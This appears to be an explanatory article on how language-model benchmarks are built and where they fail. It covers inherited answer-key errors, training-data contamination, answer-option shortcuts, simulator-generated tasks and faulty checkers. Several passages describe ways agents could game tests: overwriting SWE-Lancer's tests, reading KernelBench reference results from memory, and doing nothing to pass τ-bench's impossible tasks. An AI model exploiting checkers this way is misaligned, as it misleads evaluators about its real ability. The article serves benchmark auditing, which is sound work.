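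Another error passed through two conversions. SciBench, a set of university science questions, includes a problem about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path. The correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that also draws on other sources, gave the problem ten options, including 209.1, but marked 198.7 as correct. JudgeBench, which tests whether models can tell a better answer from a worse one, then used that key to label an answer of 198.7 as better than one of 202.7, so a judge gets credit for preferring one wrong answer to another.

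MMLU-Pro also made some sound answer keys doubtful by adding options. An MMLU question asks how viruses most commonly kill cells, and the keyed answer is programmed cell death. One of the added options is that the cell bursts as the virus multiplies, which textbooks cite just as often.

The statistical method flagged 5 of GSM-MC's 1,317 items (0.4%), far below the 9% of bad questions in the GSM8K sample. The two figures are compatible because Vendrow and colleagues removed any ambiguous or contradictory question, while the statistical method flags a question only when strong models reject the listed answer. It does not flag an unclear question if the models all read it as its writer did.

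Builders can reduce inherited errors by checking for corrected versions and public error reports before conversion, and by inspecting items where strong models disagree with the key, but neither step finds every error. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compares automatic warning signals with the expert labels for MMLU. The signals caught between two and four of the nine flawed questions that the two sets had in common. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a test about long documents, starting from questions where one system confidently disagreed with the key. It lists about 95 further items where a capable system disagreed with the key but the reviewers couldn't prove the key wrong. Because the review started from one system's failures, it can't give an error rate for the whole test.

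Translation can add new errors to the inherited ones. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates the two statistically and estimates that translation errors lower accuracy by about 6 to 8 percentage points. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) re-examines MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K maths problems translated into several languages. Stronger models had seemed worse at maths in some languages than in others, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers corrected the test. MGSM is now very easy, so a harder test might still show a real difference.

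### Exposure to the source

A model may have seen a source item during training, and rewording the item doesn't necessarily remove that advantage. For example, the answer to GSM8K's problem about Jay's snowballs is 5 hours whether the details are given in one message or split across five, so a model that remembers the answer only has to recognise the problem.

*Excess Separability* (2026) describes several kinds of exposure. The training data may include the item itself, a paraphrase, the document the question was based on, or an online discussion of the benchmark. The paper also distinguishes memorising an item from exploiting it, since a model can store an item without using it to answer.

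Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested how much rewording helps. They compared models' accuracy on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks, one of them GSM8K. Some of the models had received extra training on known test items. For each model $m$, they calculated

$$C_m = \big(A_m^{\text{original}} - A_m^{\text{paraphrase}}\big) - \big(A_0^{\text{original}} - A_0^{\text{paraphrase}}\big)$$

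where $A$ is accuracy and the subscript 0 marks the same base model before the extra training. The subtraction matters because a paraphrase can be harder for everyone. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible ending to a short text, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Without the correction, they would have looked as contaminated as models that had trained on the test.

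Models that had trained on the original test items had an average $C_m$ of 18.7 percentage points, compared with −1.2 for two models that had seen only legitimate training material. On a GSM8K leaderboard, one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places when the paraphrases replaced the original items. Rewording can therefore remove much of the advantage of having seen the exact text.

It doesn't remove the advantage of having seen a paraphrase. Models trained on the paraphrased items had a $C_m$ of −9.1, so the test classified them as clean. But after correction, they scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly written problems of the same kind, which revealed the contamination.

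The same study ranked 47 public models from about 2023 and 2024. Their order on paraphrased items was almost the same as on the originals (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. This is good evidence that exposure to the exact wording didn't favour some of these models much over others. It is weaker evidence of how much contamination had raised all their scores, because the comparison uses a Llama-2 model as its clean reference and can't detect exposure that Llama-2 shares.

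Reworded test items are common in training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", which pose the same task as a test item in different words (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test based on the programming-contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

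The team then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Memorised answers can't explain the gain on the second half, because the model had seen no version of those items. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates barely changed its accuracy. The team estimated that duplicates naturally make up 4 in 10,000 training examples, and at that rate accuracy on the unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points. The effect varied by benchmark. On MBPP, training on reworded items raised accuracy by 7 points on the unseen half and 2 points on the half that had been reworded.

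A converted item is usually a semantic duplicate of its source, so a model that has trained on the source may do better on the conversion too. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the reverse case, training on reworded items and testing on the originals, so their figures don't apply directly to conversions. Their results still suggest that new wording alone isn't enough reason to call a converted benchmark new to the models.

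Conversion guards better against memorized answers when it changes the answer. If Jay made 23 snowballs an hour instead of 20, he would gain 15 an hour and need 4 hours, so a model that recited the old answer would fail. The altered facts in MemoryAgentBench work the same way. A model that learned the method from the source problem would still have an advantage.

Other changes are harder to interpret. *D-GEN* (2025) gave MMLU questions new wrong options, and average accuracy changed little. Because the correct option was still there, models could have picked it by knowing the answer or by remembering it. A lower score after translation doesn't prove memorisation, because translation errors alone can lower scores by several points.

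Memorization can also distort a comparison between two formats. If a model has memorized the original wording, its score on the original is too high, and the drop after conversion looks larger than it should. The joined-up list in the staging experiments by Laban and colleagues partly guards against this, because it also replaces the original wording and models scored nearly as high on it as on the original.

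For a claim about absolute ability, the best remedy is for the builder to write new items of the same kind and keep them private, though this requires much of the work that conversion was meant to save.

### A narrow or slanted sample

Many benchmark builders use the items that are easiest to get, a practice called convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks in their review relied on it exclusively and another 27.0% in part. Their example is AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that people can handle on paper. A problem is more likely to need the square root of 1,764, which is exactly 42, than that of 1,765. A model's score on such problems wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers, which LLMs find difficult.

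Competition problems keep their easy numbers when they are rewritten as a conversation or translated into another language. A benchmark builder could change the numbers and recalculate the answers, which would also make memorised answers less useful. But the difficulty that the original competition established would no longer apply to the changed problems.

A source can also be slanted towards one country. According to Gema and colleagues, MMLU's law and accounting questions assume American rules without mentioning them, and many other subjects lean towards the United States and the West. A virology question, for example, refers to "the Latino population" as if the reader were in the US. Gema and colleagues don't count the affected questions, so their audit can't show how much the slant changes a score.

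A translated benchmark keeps the slant of its source. A perfect Hindi translation of a question about American law still tests American law, and a model that answers according to Indian law will be marked wrong. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) lists such mismatches between a test and the place where its language is used among the main risks of multilingual benchmarks.

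Writing local questions from scratch would make them more relevant but not necessarily more accurate. The same paper reports a manual audit of IndicIFEval, an instruction-following test in Indian languages. The part people had written directly in those languages contained substantially more suspect items than the translated part. Some of the scoring programs also relied on assumptions from English that don't hold for Indian scripts.

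Bean and colleagues recommend defining the full range of tasks first and then sampling from it at random or by category. This helps only if the source covers that range. Drawing equal numbers of questions from all 57 MMLU subjects would give a balanced sample of MMLU, but it wouldn't add any questions on Indian law. When the source leaves out part of the range, the builder has to write the missing items or make a narrower claim about what the score measures.

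### Options that reveal the answer

Models can often pick the correct option without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) cites an accuracy of up to 70% on HellaSwag, where guessing among four endings would give 25%. On MMMU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the paper reports 51% without the question or image. This can happen when, for instance, the correct option is more carefully worded than the others or the wrong ones are implausible in any context.

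These figures show that the shortcut exists, but not that models rely on it when they can read the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compares models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Both beat chance when given only the answer options, but reasoning raised accuracy more when the question was also visible, which suggests that the reasoning uses the question.

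A conversion that keeps the multiple-choice options also keeps the shortcut they provide, and removing them can lower scores considerably. On the news questions in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 11.0 percentage points higher with multiple choice than with free answers, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini scored 21.3 points higher. The gap varied by language, reaching 32 points for GPT-5 in Arabic. The comparison used the most favourable of three graders for the free answers, so one overly strict grader can't explain the difference.

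Current models show the same pattern in medicine. *From Small to Large* (2026) tests twelve of them on four medical benchmarks. They reach or exceed expert level on multiple-choice questions but do much worse on the same questions without options. The smaller models trail their larger counterparts by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, and the gap widens for all six providers. A hospital relying on multiple-choice scores to choose a small model to run on its own computers could easily underestimate how much worse it is than a larger one.

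Removing the options takes away legitimate help as well as the shortcut, so the fall in accuracy reflects both. Options can show how precise the answer should be, for example, and some questions are ambiguous without them. The medical study also had models reconstruct each question from its four options, and the strongest model succeeded about 25% of the time. The models may have remembered the questions or worked them out, and easy questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

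A builder can measure the shortcut by testing models on the options alone before converting a dataset. New wrong options can reduce it, but *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), citing guidelines for teachers, explains that they must be truly wrong, must not make the correct answer easy to guess and must not be too easy to rule out. Language models don't reliably write such options. *Answer Matching* suggests that options written by models make the shortcut worse. *D-GEN* reports that on questions whose correct answer is "all of these", the model sometimes added a false option, which made the listed answer false too.

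### The case for reuse

Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to prefer new datasets to reused ones. This makes sense for contamination and sampling, but new datasets don't reliably have better answer keys. For example, experts found errors in more than half of the items in Spider 2.0-Snow, the recent successor to a widely used set of database questions.

An old dataset's faults are at least easier to find. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) notes that users have reported wrong labels on the public project page of LongMemEval, one of the sources of MemoryAgentBench. Anyone converting LongMemEval can read those reports first. Public annotations also let researchers test tools that look for errors. Truong and colleagues used the 88 known bad questions in GSM8K to compare their statistical warning signals with simpler ones. They then applied their method to nine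 benchmarks, where up to 84% of the flagged questions proved faulty.

Stored results from the source are another advantage. Xiao and Cheng did their contamination study on a laptop without running any models, because other researchers had already published each model's answers to each item. With such records, a builder can tell how hard each source item was before conversion and which items became unexpectedly harder or easier after it.

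Some sources also come with human scores, which are valuable because only 32.4% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues included a comparison with people. Those scores apply only to the original format. People who answered multiple-choice questions might score differently without the options, or with the details spread over five messages, so a converted test needs its own human baseline.

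Reusing a dataset is most valuable when researchers are studying the change itself, as in the staging experiments, because the tasks and answer keys can stay the same. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone reusing a dataset document every change, report the source's known weaknesses and compare performance on the old and new versions.

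## How a scripted simulator produces tasks and answers

A simulator can produce its own answers because it keeps a full record of its artificial world, whereas a converted benchmark depends on an answer key that somebody else wrote. For example, after moving a football from the kitchen to the garden, the simulator can answer "Where is the football?" by looking up the football's location, so no annotator has to work out the answer from the story.

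In symbols, the world starts in a state $s_0$, and a fixed rule $T$ gives the next state after each action $a_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), \qquad y = g(s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

A small program $g$ computes the answer key $y$ from the simulator's states by looking something up, counting or comparing. The model under test gets a text about the simulated events instead of the states, so the key is right for that model only if the text contains everything that $g$ uses and nothing that contradicts it.

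*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) describes an early example, bAbI. Its simulator had characters walk between rooms and pick things up, and computed the answers from the simulated world. It used fixed lists of synonyms to turn each command into a sentence ("get" became "picked up" or "grabbed"), which kept the text close to the simulated events but limited its vocabulary to about 150 words.

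Newer generators produce much richer material. *PhantomWiki* (2025) describes a program that invents a population of characters and facts about them on request. Users set the difficulty by choosing the number of reasoning steps and documents. In the synthetic part of *AMA-Bench*, the builders know all the rules of the world, so they can calculate an agent's best course of action, add random missteps and generate questions about any state along the way. *Ground Truth First* (2026) contrasts starting from known facts with the usual method for conversation benchmarks, where builders first produce a dialogue and then extract the answers from it.

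### The four phases of CAME-Bench

CAME-Bench, a memory test that Yang and colleagues published in January 2026, illustrates the procedure in detail. Half of the test is travel planning and half is debates.

The first phase creates a closed world. For travel, it contains 100 places to stay, 100 restaurants and 100 attractions, which all the travel conversations share. Their names come from Greek mythology (such as the Menelaus Spartan Grill), and their prices and ratings come from plausible ranges. Inventing the entities stops a model from answering from general knowledge. That risk is large. *Ground Truth First* cites MemGym, a test in which models answered 70% to 85% of supposed memory questions from their training alone when the entities were real. The debate half has less protection because its world is a collection of real evidence from the web, about 50 snippets per topic in the shorter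 debates and 200 in the longest. The builders label each snippet only with an author and year, but its facts are still real.

In the second phase, a planner writes a storyboard of symbolic operations. A travel plan uses five kinds: setting the date, proposing an option, asking for details, comparing options and deciding. Rules restrict the order of operations. For example, a hotel must be proposed before anyone can ask about it, compare it with other proposals or choose it. In a debate, a speaker can concede a point only after it has been attacked and defended. Each operation records the actor, the goal and the details involved. The planner also returns to the same entities in different contexts, so that a search for a hotel's name finds several passages but only one contains the answer.

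A language model then translates each operation into natural language, and a second model checks that the sentence conveys the operation. In the last phase, the builders make the text harder to follow by splitting long speeches into several turns and replacing names with indirect references. For example, "Apollo Hotel" might become "the second hotel I mentioned for Day 1".

| Subset | Average length in tokens | Conversations | Questions |
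|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 23,000 | 6 | 144 |
| Medium | 137,000 | 6 | 168 |
| Large | 408,000 | 2 | 61 |

The large subset has only two conversations because such long ones are expensive to generate. One unusual conversation could affect dozens of answers, as with the joined LongMemEval dialogues.

### A miniature example

Suppose a world contains two hotels, Alder House at $120 a night and Birch Court at $95. A planner produces five operations, and a language model puts them into words.

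| | Operation in the record | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set date: day 1 | "Let's plan day 1." |
| 2 | Propose hotel: Alder House | "Alder House looks nice." |
| 3 | Propose hotel: Birch Court | "Birch Court could work too." |
| 4 | Compare prices: Alder House $120, Birch Court $95 | "Alder House is $120 a night and Birch Court is $95." |
| 5 | Choose hotel: Birch Court | "Let's take Birch Court." |

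The rewriting phase changes the last sentence to "Let's take the second hotel I mentioned." The question is "How much per night does the hotel chosen for day 1 cost?" To compute the answer key, a program finds the last hotel decision for day 1, Birch Court, and looks up its price, $95. A model that reads the conversation must first work out which hotel was mentioned second.

If the traveller later switches to Alder House, the planner adds a sixth operation and the same program returns $120. The builder has to decide whether a question covers only the final choice or every choice made along the way. CAME-Bench includes both kinds of question, and they need different programs.

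Translation can make the text disagree with the record. If the model writes $59 instead of $95, the key no longer matches the text, but checking each sentence against its operation should catch the error. Additions are harder to catch. Suppose the model expands the second sentence to "Like Cedar Lodge, where we stayed last year, Alder House looks nice." The sentence still conveys the proposal, so it passes the check. But Cedar Lodge is now the first hotel the traveller mentions and Alder House is the second, so a careful reader answers $120. The key still gives $95 because the record doesn't include Cedar Lodge.

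The rewriting step creates the reference that makes this addition harmful, and it can also introduce errors of its own, such as writing "first" instead of "second". Yang and colleagues describe checking the sentences during the translation phase, before the rewriting, although they also verify samples of the benchmark afterwards.

Their published sample conversation, which they altered slightly to avoid revealing test material, shows traces of these steps. The traveller asks about "the 1th restaurant I raised before", and the assistant gives a price for "Breakfast at It". The assistant first describes that restaurant as unpretentious, with simple food, but calls it an upscale place for a luxurious meal once the price of $76.22 comes up. These slips don't change the names or prices, so an answer key based on those would still be right, but the key to a question about "the upscale restaurant"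 might be wrong.

*Ground Truth First* uses a list of facts for each scripted event. A verifier checks that the text contains every listed fact and requests a new version if one is missing. After repeated failures, the text goes into the benchmark with a warning. This guards well against omissions, but a check for missing facts wouldn't catch an added detail such as Cedar Lodge.

### Who words the answer

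CAME-Bench uses a language model, not just a deterministic program, to produce its answer key. For each question, the builders select the relevant operations from the record, and GPT-4o mini writes a reference answer from them. Error is unlikely when the answer is a single price, but the model might omit something when the question asks for a list, such as all the evidence that one side of a debate used.

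The scoring method would then penalise a correct answer. CAME-Bench uses F1, which combines precision (the share of the given items that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct items that were given):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the true list has five items and the reference answer omits one, a perfect response gets a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. A builder could avoid this for lists of names by copying the items directly from the record.

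In *World Models Meet Language Models*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026) built VRQABench by turning mazes and box-pushing puzzles into 4,636 multiple-choice questions about what will happen next. A search program solves each puzzle and calculates the answer, such as the number of turns on the shortest path. Language models write the question and the wrong options and filter out poor items, and people then check every item that remains. The human check still matters when a program calculates the answer. If a maze had two equally short routes with different numbers of turns, the program could return one number and a model being tested could correctly give the other.

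### An environment in which an agent acts

In CAME-Bench the events are over before the test begins. The other main design gives the agent a world to change and checks the result. τ-bench, the customer-service test whose "impossible" airline tasks an agent could pass by doing nothing, has the standard parts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built one shop and one airline, each with:

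- a database, which for the shop holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders
- tools, which are small programs that read or change the database, since the agent can't open it directly
- a written policy that the agent has to follow
- a customer, played by GPT-4 from a script that the agent never sees
- a check of the database once the conversation ends.

The tools enforce some of the policy. If the agent enters a payment method that the customer doesn't have, the tool returns an error. Other rules appear only in the written policy. For instance, the airline's baggage allowance depends on cabin and membership level, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters.

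In one shop task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Under her script, if she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. Returning the bottle would save her $54.04 and the exchange would save her $41.64, so the agent should process the return.

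The score is $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct return would produce, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". What the agent looks up and how it phrases its messages don't otherwise affect the score. Yao and colleagues concede that the rule is incomplete, because an agent that makes the return without first asking Mei to confirm it breaks the policy and still passes.

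The answer key here has a weaker foundation than CAME-Bench's because, although the program can correctly calculate what the database looks like after Mei's return, a person decided that the return was the correct action. Yao and colleagues designed the databases, tools and policies by hand and used GPT-4 to write code that fills the databases. They then wrote each customer's script, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on the task, and revised the script until they saw no ambiguity. They could record the correct actions by copying and editing those of the trial agent.

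Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) automated much of this for a new telephone-support section in *τ²-Bench*. They built tasks from small faults, each defined by three sets of functions. The first sets up the fault, for example by switching the customer's phone to airplane mode. The second gives the solution, in this case switching airplane mode off, and the third tests the final state, such as whether the phone has service. A program combines faults by taking at most one from each group of alternatives. Five groups of two faults each would give $3^5 - 1 = 242$ combinations. The actual 15 groups gave 2,285 tasks, from which the team selected 114 with a balanced mix of problems and difficulty.

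For every task, the program sets up the faults, applies the solution and confirms that the problem persists until the last step and that the final state passes all the tests. Barres and colleagues call the result provably correct. The proof shows that the listed solution works, but not that an agent can find it from the policy or that no unwanted series of actions would also pass. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, a survey of tests for robots and similar systems, conclude that automation often shifts the effort from writing a benchmark to validating and maintaining it.

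### What a resettable world allows

Because the environment can return to its starting state, researchers can run the same task many times and measure reliability. Yao and colleagues introduced a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate for one task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

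and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. An agent that solves a task in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25% eight times out of eight.

The gap persists in newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, which has 507 business tasks in areas such as retail, insurance and IT support. Its checks accept any valid route and reject missing, wrong or extra changes to the database. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, but its pass^20 was 47.5%.

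Access to the simulator's state also affects scoring. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations in τ²-bench's simulated shop and airline and had an LLM judge read the transcripts. The judge agreed with the database check only 56.2% of the time, although it nearly always repeated its own verdict when asked again. Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, but in 11 conversations the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A simple rule that compared expected with actual database changes caught all 11.

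The current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, corrects faults in the older tasks and adds banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents. It still scores the banking tasks by the changes to the simulated database.

### Assumptions built into the world

A program can compute answers without error even when its simulated world is a poor model of the real one. The rules for what characters can do are one source of unrealistic assumptions. In CAME-Bench, every decision follows an earlier proposal in the conversation, so a memory system can always trace a chosen hotel back to when it was proposed. A real traveller might announce a booking made elsewhere and never mention the alternatives.

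τ-bench has to make sure that each task has exactly one correct final database, which is why Mei Davis comes with an instruction for the case where she can't have both things. Actual customers often don't know what they would want in that case, and part of a service worker's job is to help them decide. The design leaves little room to test this, because a customer who could reasonably go either way would make the check unreliable.

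The choice of rules can also change what a score measures. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, but from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so the model mostly didn't need to be given them. A high score there is thus weak evidence that an agent reads and follows a policy. The airline tests this much better because its rules are arbitrary.

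Entity lists also reflect assumptions. The CAME-Bench sample includes a $170.24 breakfast at a restaurant rated 2.7. Odd combinations like this are useful in a memory test because a model can't guess them, but they would be a defect in a test of whether an assistant gives sensible travel advice.

Some of the assumptions come from language models. *DynamicMem* (2026) describes a memory benchmark in which models from one family expand the user profiles, write the background of the world and generate the chains of events and the app records. The builders can trace each record to a profile and a planned event, but tracing won't reveal whether that family tends to produce similar people with similar habits. In τ-bench, the builders used a GPT-4 Turbo agent to refine the scripts. They acknowledge some "implicit bias" from this but don't measure it. They rechecked tasks where that agent rarely succeeded,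 so they were less likely to notice an ambiguity that it happened to resolve in the intended way.

### Builders who also compete

The designers' choice of difficulty needs the most scrutiny when they also have a system to promote. Yang and colleagues introduced CAME-Bench in the same paper as STITCH, their own memory system, and both target the problem of similar facts that recur under different goals.

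STITCH and CAME-Bench overlap in structure as well as topic. STITCH labels each step of a history with the current goal (such as "Day 2 Itinerary"), the type of action and the kinds of detail involved. The CAME-Bench planner builds each step from a goal, an action and the relevant details. Although STITCH has no access to the plan and has to infer its labels from the text, text generated from such a plan probably fits those labels better than ordinary conversation would.

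On the large subset, STITCH has an F1 of 0.59, and SeCom, the best of the 13 competitors, has 0.24. Without the goal labels, STITCH drops to 0.21. This drop could mean that goal labels are generally useful for long histories, or that they work because the benchmark's text comes in blocks with one goal each. With GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker underlying model, STITCH's lead on the large subset shrinks to 0.31 against SeCom's 0.22, and on the small subset STITCH does worse than the same model reading the whole conversation.

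The obvious remedy is to test the system on benchmarks that other people built, and Yang and colleagues used two. On LongMemEval, they used small random samples from each of three versions.

| LongMemEval sample | STITCH | Best competitor | Difference in questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 questions | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| 50 questions | 86% | 84% | 1 |
| 15 questions | 80% | 67% | 2 |

STITCH has the highest or joint-highest score each time, but three questions are too few to show that it is better. On LoCoMo, the other outside test, it scored 70.3% and trailed three competitors, including GPT-5 mini with the full text, which scored 81.1%. Yang and colleagues examined 60 of STITCH's failures there and attributed 53% of them to questions about details with little connection to any goal. They reasonably present this as a limit on what STITCH is for, but it also means that LoCoMo doesn't directly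 test their claim about it.

It is acceptable for one team to build both the test and the system, since people who have studied a weakness closely are well placed to do both. Weston and colleagues published bAbI together with an improved model of their own, though it failed some of the tasks. The outside results show that STITCH is a competent memory system beyond its builders' own data, but not that its large lead on CAME-Bench would carry over to other long histories with competing goals. A better test would use such histories written by another team without a plan made of goals, actions and details.

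## Faulty tasks, faulty checkers and shortcuts in simulated environments

A simulated test can have faults in the setup of its environment, the task, the checker or the wording of the generated text. A website that no longer loads lowers every agent's score, while a careless checker can raise scores by giving credit to an agent that did nothing.

Zhu and colleagues, who separated task validity from outcome validity, turned the known faults into a list of yes-or-no questions called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One question is whether the environment clears leftover data before each task, and another is whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. In July 2025 they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed at least one question on task validity, seven failed at least one on outcome validity, and none met every standard for reporting results. Only Cybench,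 a set of hacking exercises, failed no questions on either kind of validity.

These counts mix serious faults with minor ones, so the estimated effects on scores are more informative. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, is among the seven with task-validity flaws only because its instructions don't give the versions of tools such as Python.

| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect |
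|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming jobs | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| OSWorld, desktop computer use | Websites changed after release | Scores on tasks in the Chrome browser 28 points too low |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On impossible tasks, an unchanged database counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench, programs for graphics chips | The test inputs vary too little | Share of correct programs 31 points too high |
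| WebArena, tasks on copies of real websites | Loose text matching and an unreliable LLM judge | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |

The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures show what an agent could score by exploiting the fault, not how much the fault inflated published results. The KernelBench figure is stronger evidence of wrong scores because it comes from programs that an AI system had written and the benchmark had already graded.

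### Faults in the world's setup

SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive on a file system that the agent could access. A ZIP password hides the contents of files but not their names, and it doesn't prevent the files from being replaced, so an agent could swap each test for one that checks whether 1 equals 1.

KernelBench had a similar leak in the computer's memory. It ran the reference program first and the agent's program second, in the same process, so the agent's program could read the correct result from memory instead of calculating it. Changes left by earlier runs can also affect the outcomes of later tasks. *Surfer 2* (2025), which introduces an agent for operating computers, describes WebArena's tasks as interdependent for this reason. Two equally capable agents might then get different scores because they did the tasks in a different order.

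Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and by the time Zhu and colleagues examined the benchmark, changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks. They estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points. But 13 out of 46 is 28%, so that is the most any agent's score on the Chrome tasks could have fallen. UI-TARS would have lost that much only if it could have solved all 13 tasks on the old sites.

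Even a frozen environment may not run properly on someone else's computer. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of official checkers, ran the reference solutions of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line. In 22 tasks the reference solution failed the task's tests, 10 gave no verdict, and one environment wouldn't build. *Veritas* treats these as problems with staging the tasks on its own system, so they aren't evidence that half the benchmark is broken, but they show how easily an outside group could record a failure unrelated to the agent.

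A setup error also affected a closely watched test of late 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in.

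The models were supposed to start outside the protected part of the network. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a mistake in the router's configuration let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the range. They could therefore reach protected services and the servers that control logins without first breaking into an outer machine. They still had no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

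AISI still concludes that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's scale. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since more money, better tools or human guidance might take the models further. The fault was in the range's router, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access, yet it made no progress. The access alone therefore wasn't enough to solve the range, and the newer models had to find their own way through hardened systems.

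The "floor" applies to the test that the models actually took. The runs set no floor for the harder test that AISI had planned, because nobody knows how often the models would have got past the outer machines. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately. (The range differed from a real company in other ways too. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.)

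### Faults in the task

Many faulty tasks have instructions that don't match what the checker tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision that repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Of these, 16 had instructions that didn't match their tests, 12 had drifted since release, and 8 had problems in the environment. Some tasks had more than one fault.

A builder can fix such a mismatch by changing either the instructions or the tests. Z.ai, which had audited the same benchmark earlier, edited the instructions to state what the tests check. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often loosened the tests to accept any correct solution. *Benchmarks as Software* argues for loosening, because an instruction that spells out the test reveals part of the solution. That seems right when the original instruction was clear and the test was too narrow. If the instruction was vague, no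 test can establish what the agent should have done, so someone has to rewrite the instruction.

Language models can introduce this mismatch when they reword tasks for variety. *Faster and Better?* (2026) found 22 bugs in seven benchmarks for models that control robots. In one task, some of the rewritten instructions tell the robot to carry bread with its left arm, but the task's demonstration uses the right arm and the checker doesn't test which arm moved. A robot can ignore the specified arm and still pass, so the added wording makes the test look more demanding than it is.

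A simulator can also compute the right state of the world and still have a wrong answer key for what the agent should tell the user. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer asks to cancel two flight reservations and wants to know the total cost of the others. The agent makes all five expected tool calls, leaves the database in the right state and correctly reports \$708 for the two remaining reservations, which cost \$402 and \$306. But the answer key requires 1,628, which includes the cancelled reservations, so the checker records a failure.

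The original airline tasks in τ-bench had many faults of this sort. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a cleaned version on a Princeton University site, keeps only 26 of the 50. Some of the excluded tasks have answer keys that list the wrong passenger details or cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling. Others are ambiguous or ask for changes to flights whose dates have already passed. The remaining tasks are more trustworthy, but each one is worth almost 4 points of the score, so small differences between agents mean little.

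Automatically generated tasks still need human review. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds upset or impatient customers to tasks like these, replayed every reference solution by program, then reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found that 101 (17%) still needed correction.

### Checkers that accept too much

Zhu and colleagues found that the do-nothing agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks but 6% on its shop tasks, because fewer shop requests are impossible. A second trivial agent, which sent the customer the entire database, scored higher, with 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks, because a few tasks also require specific text in the agent's messages and the database contains it.

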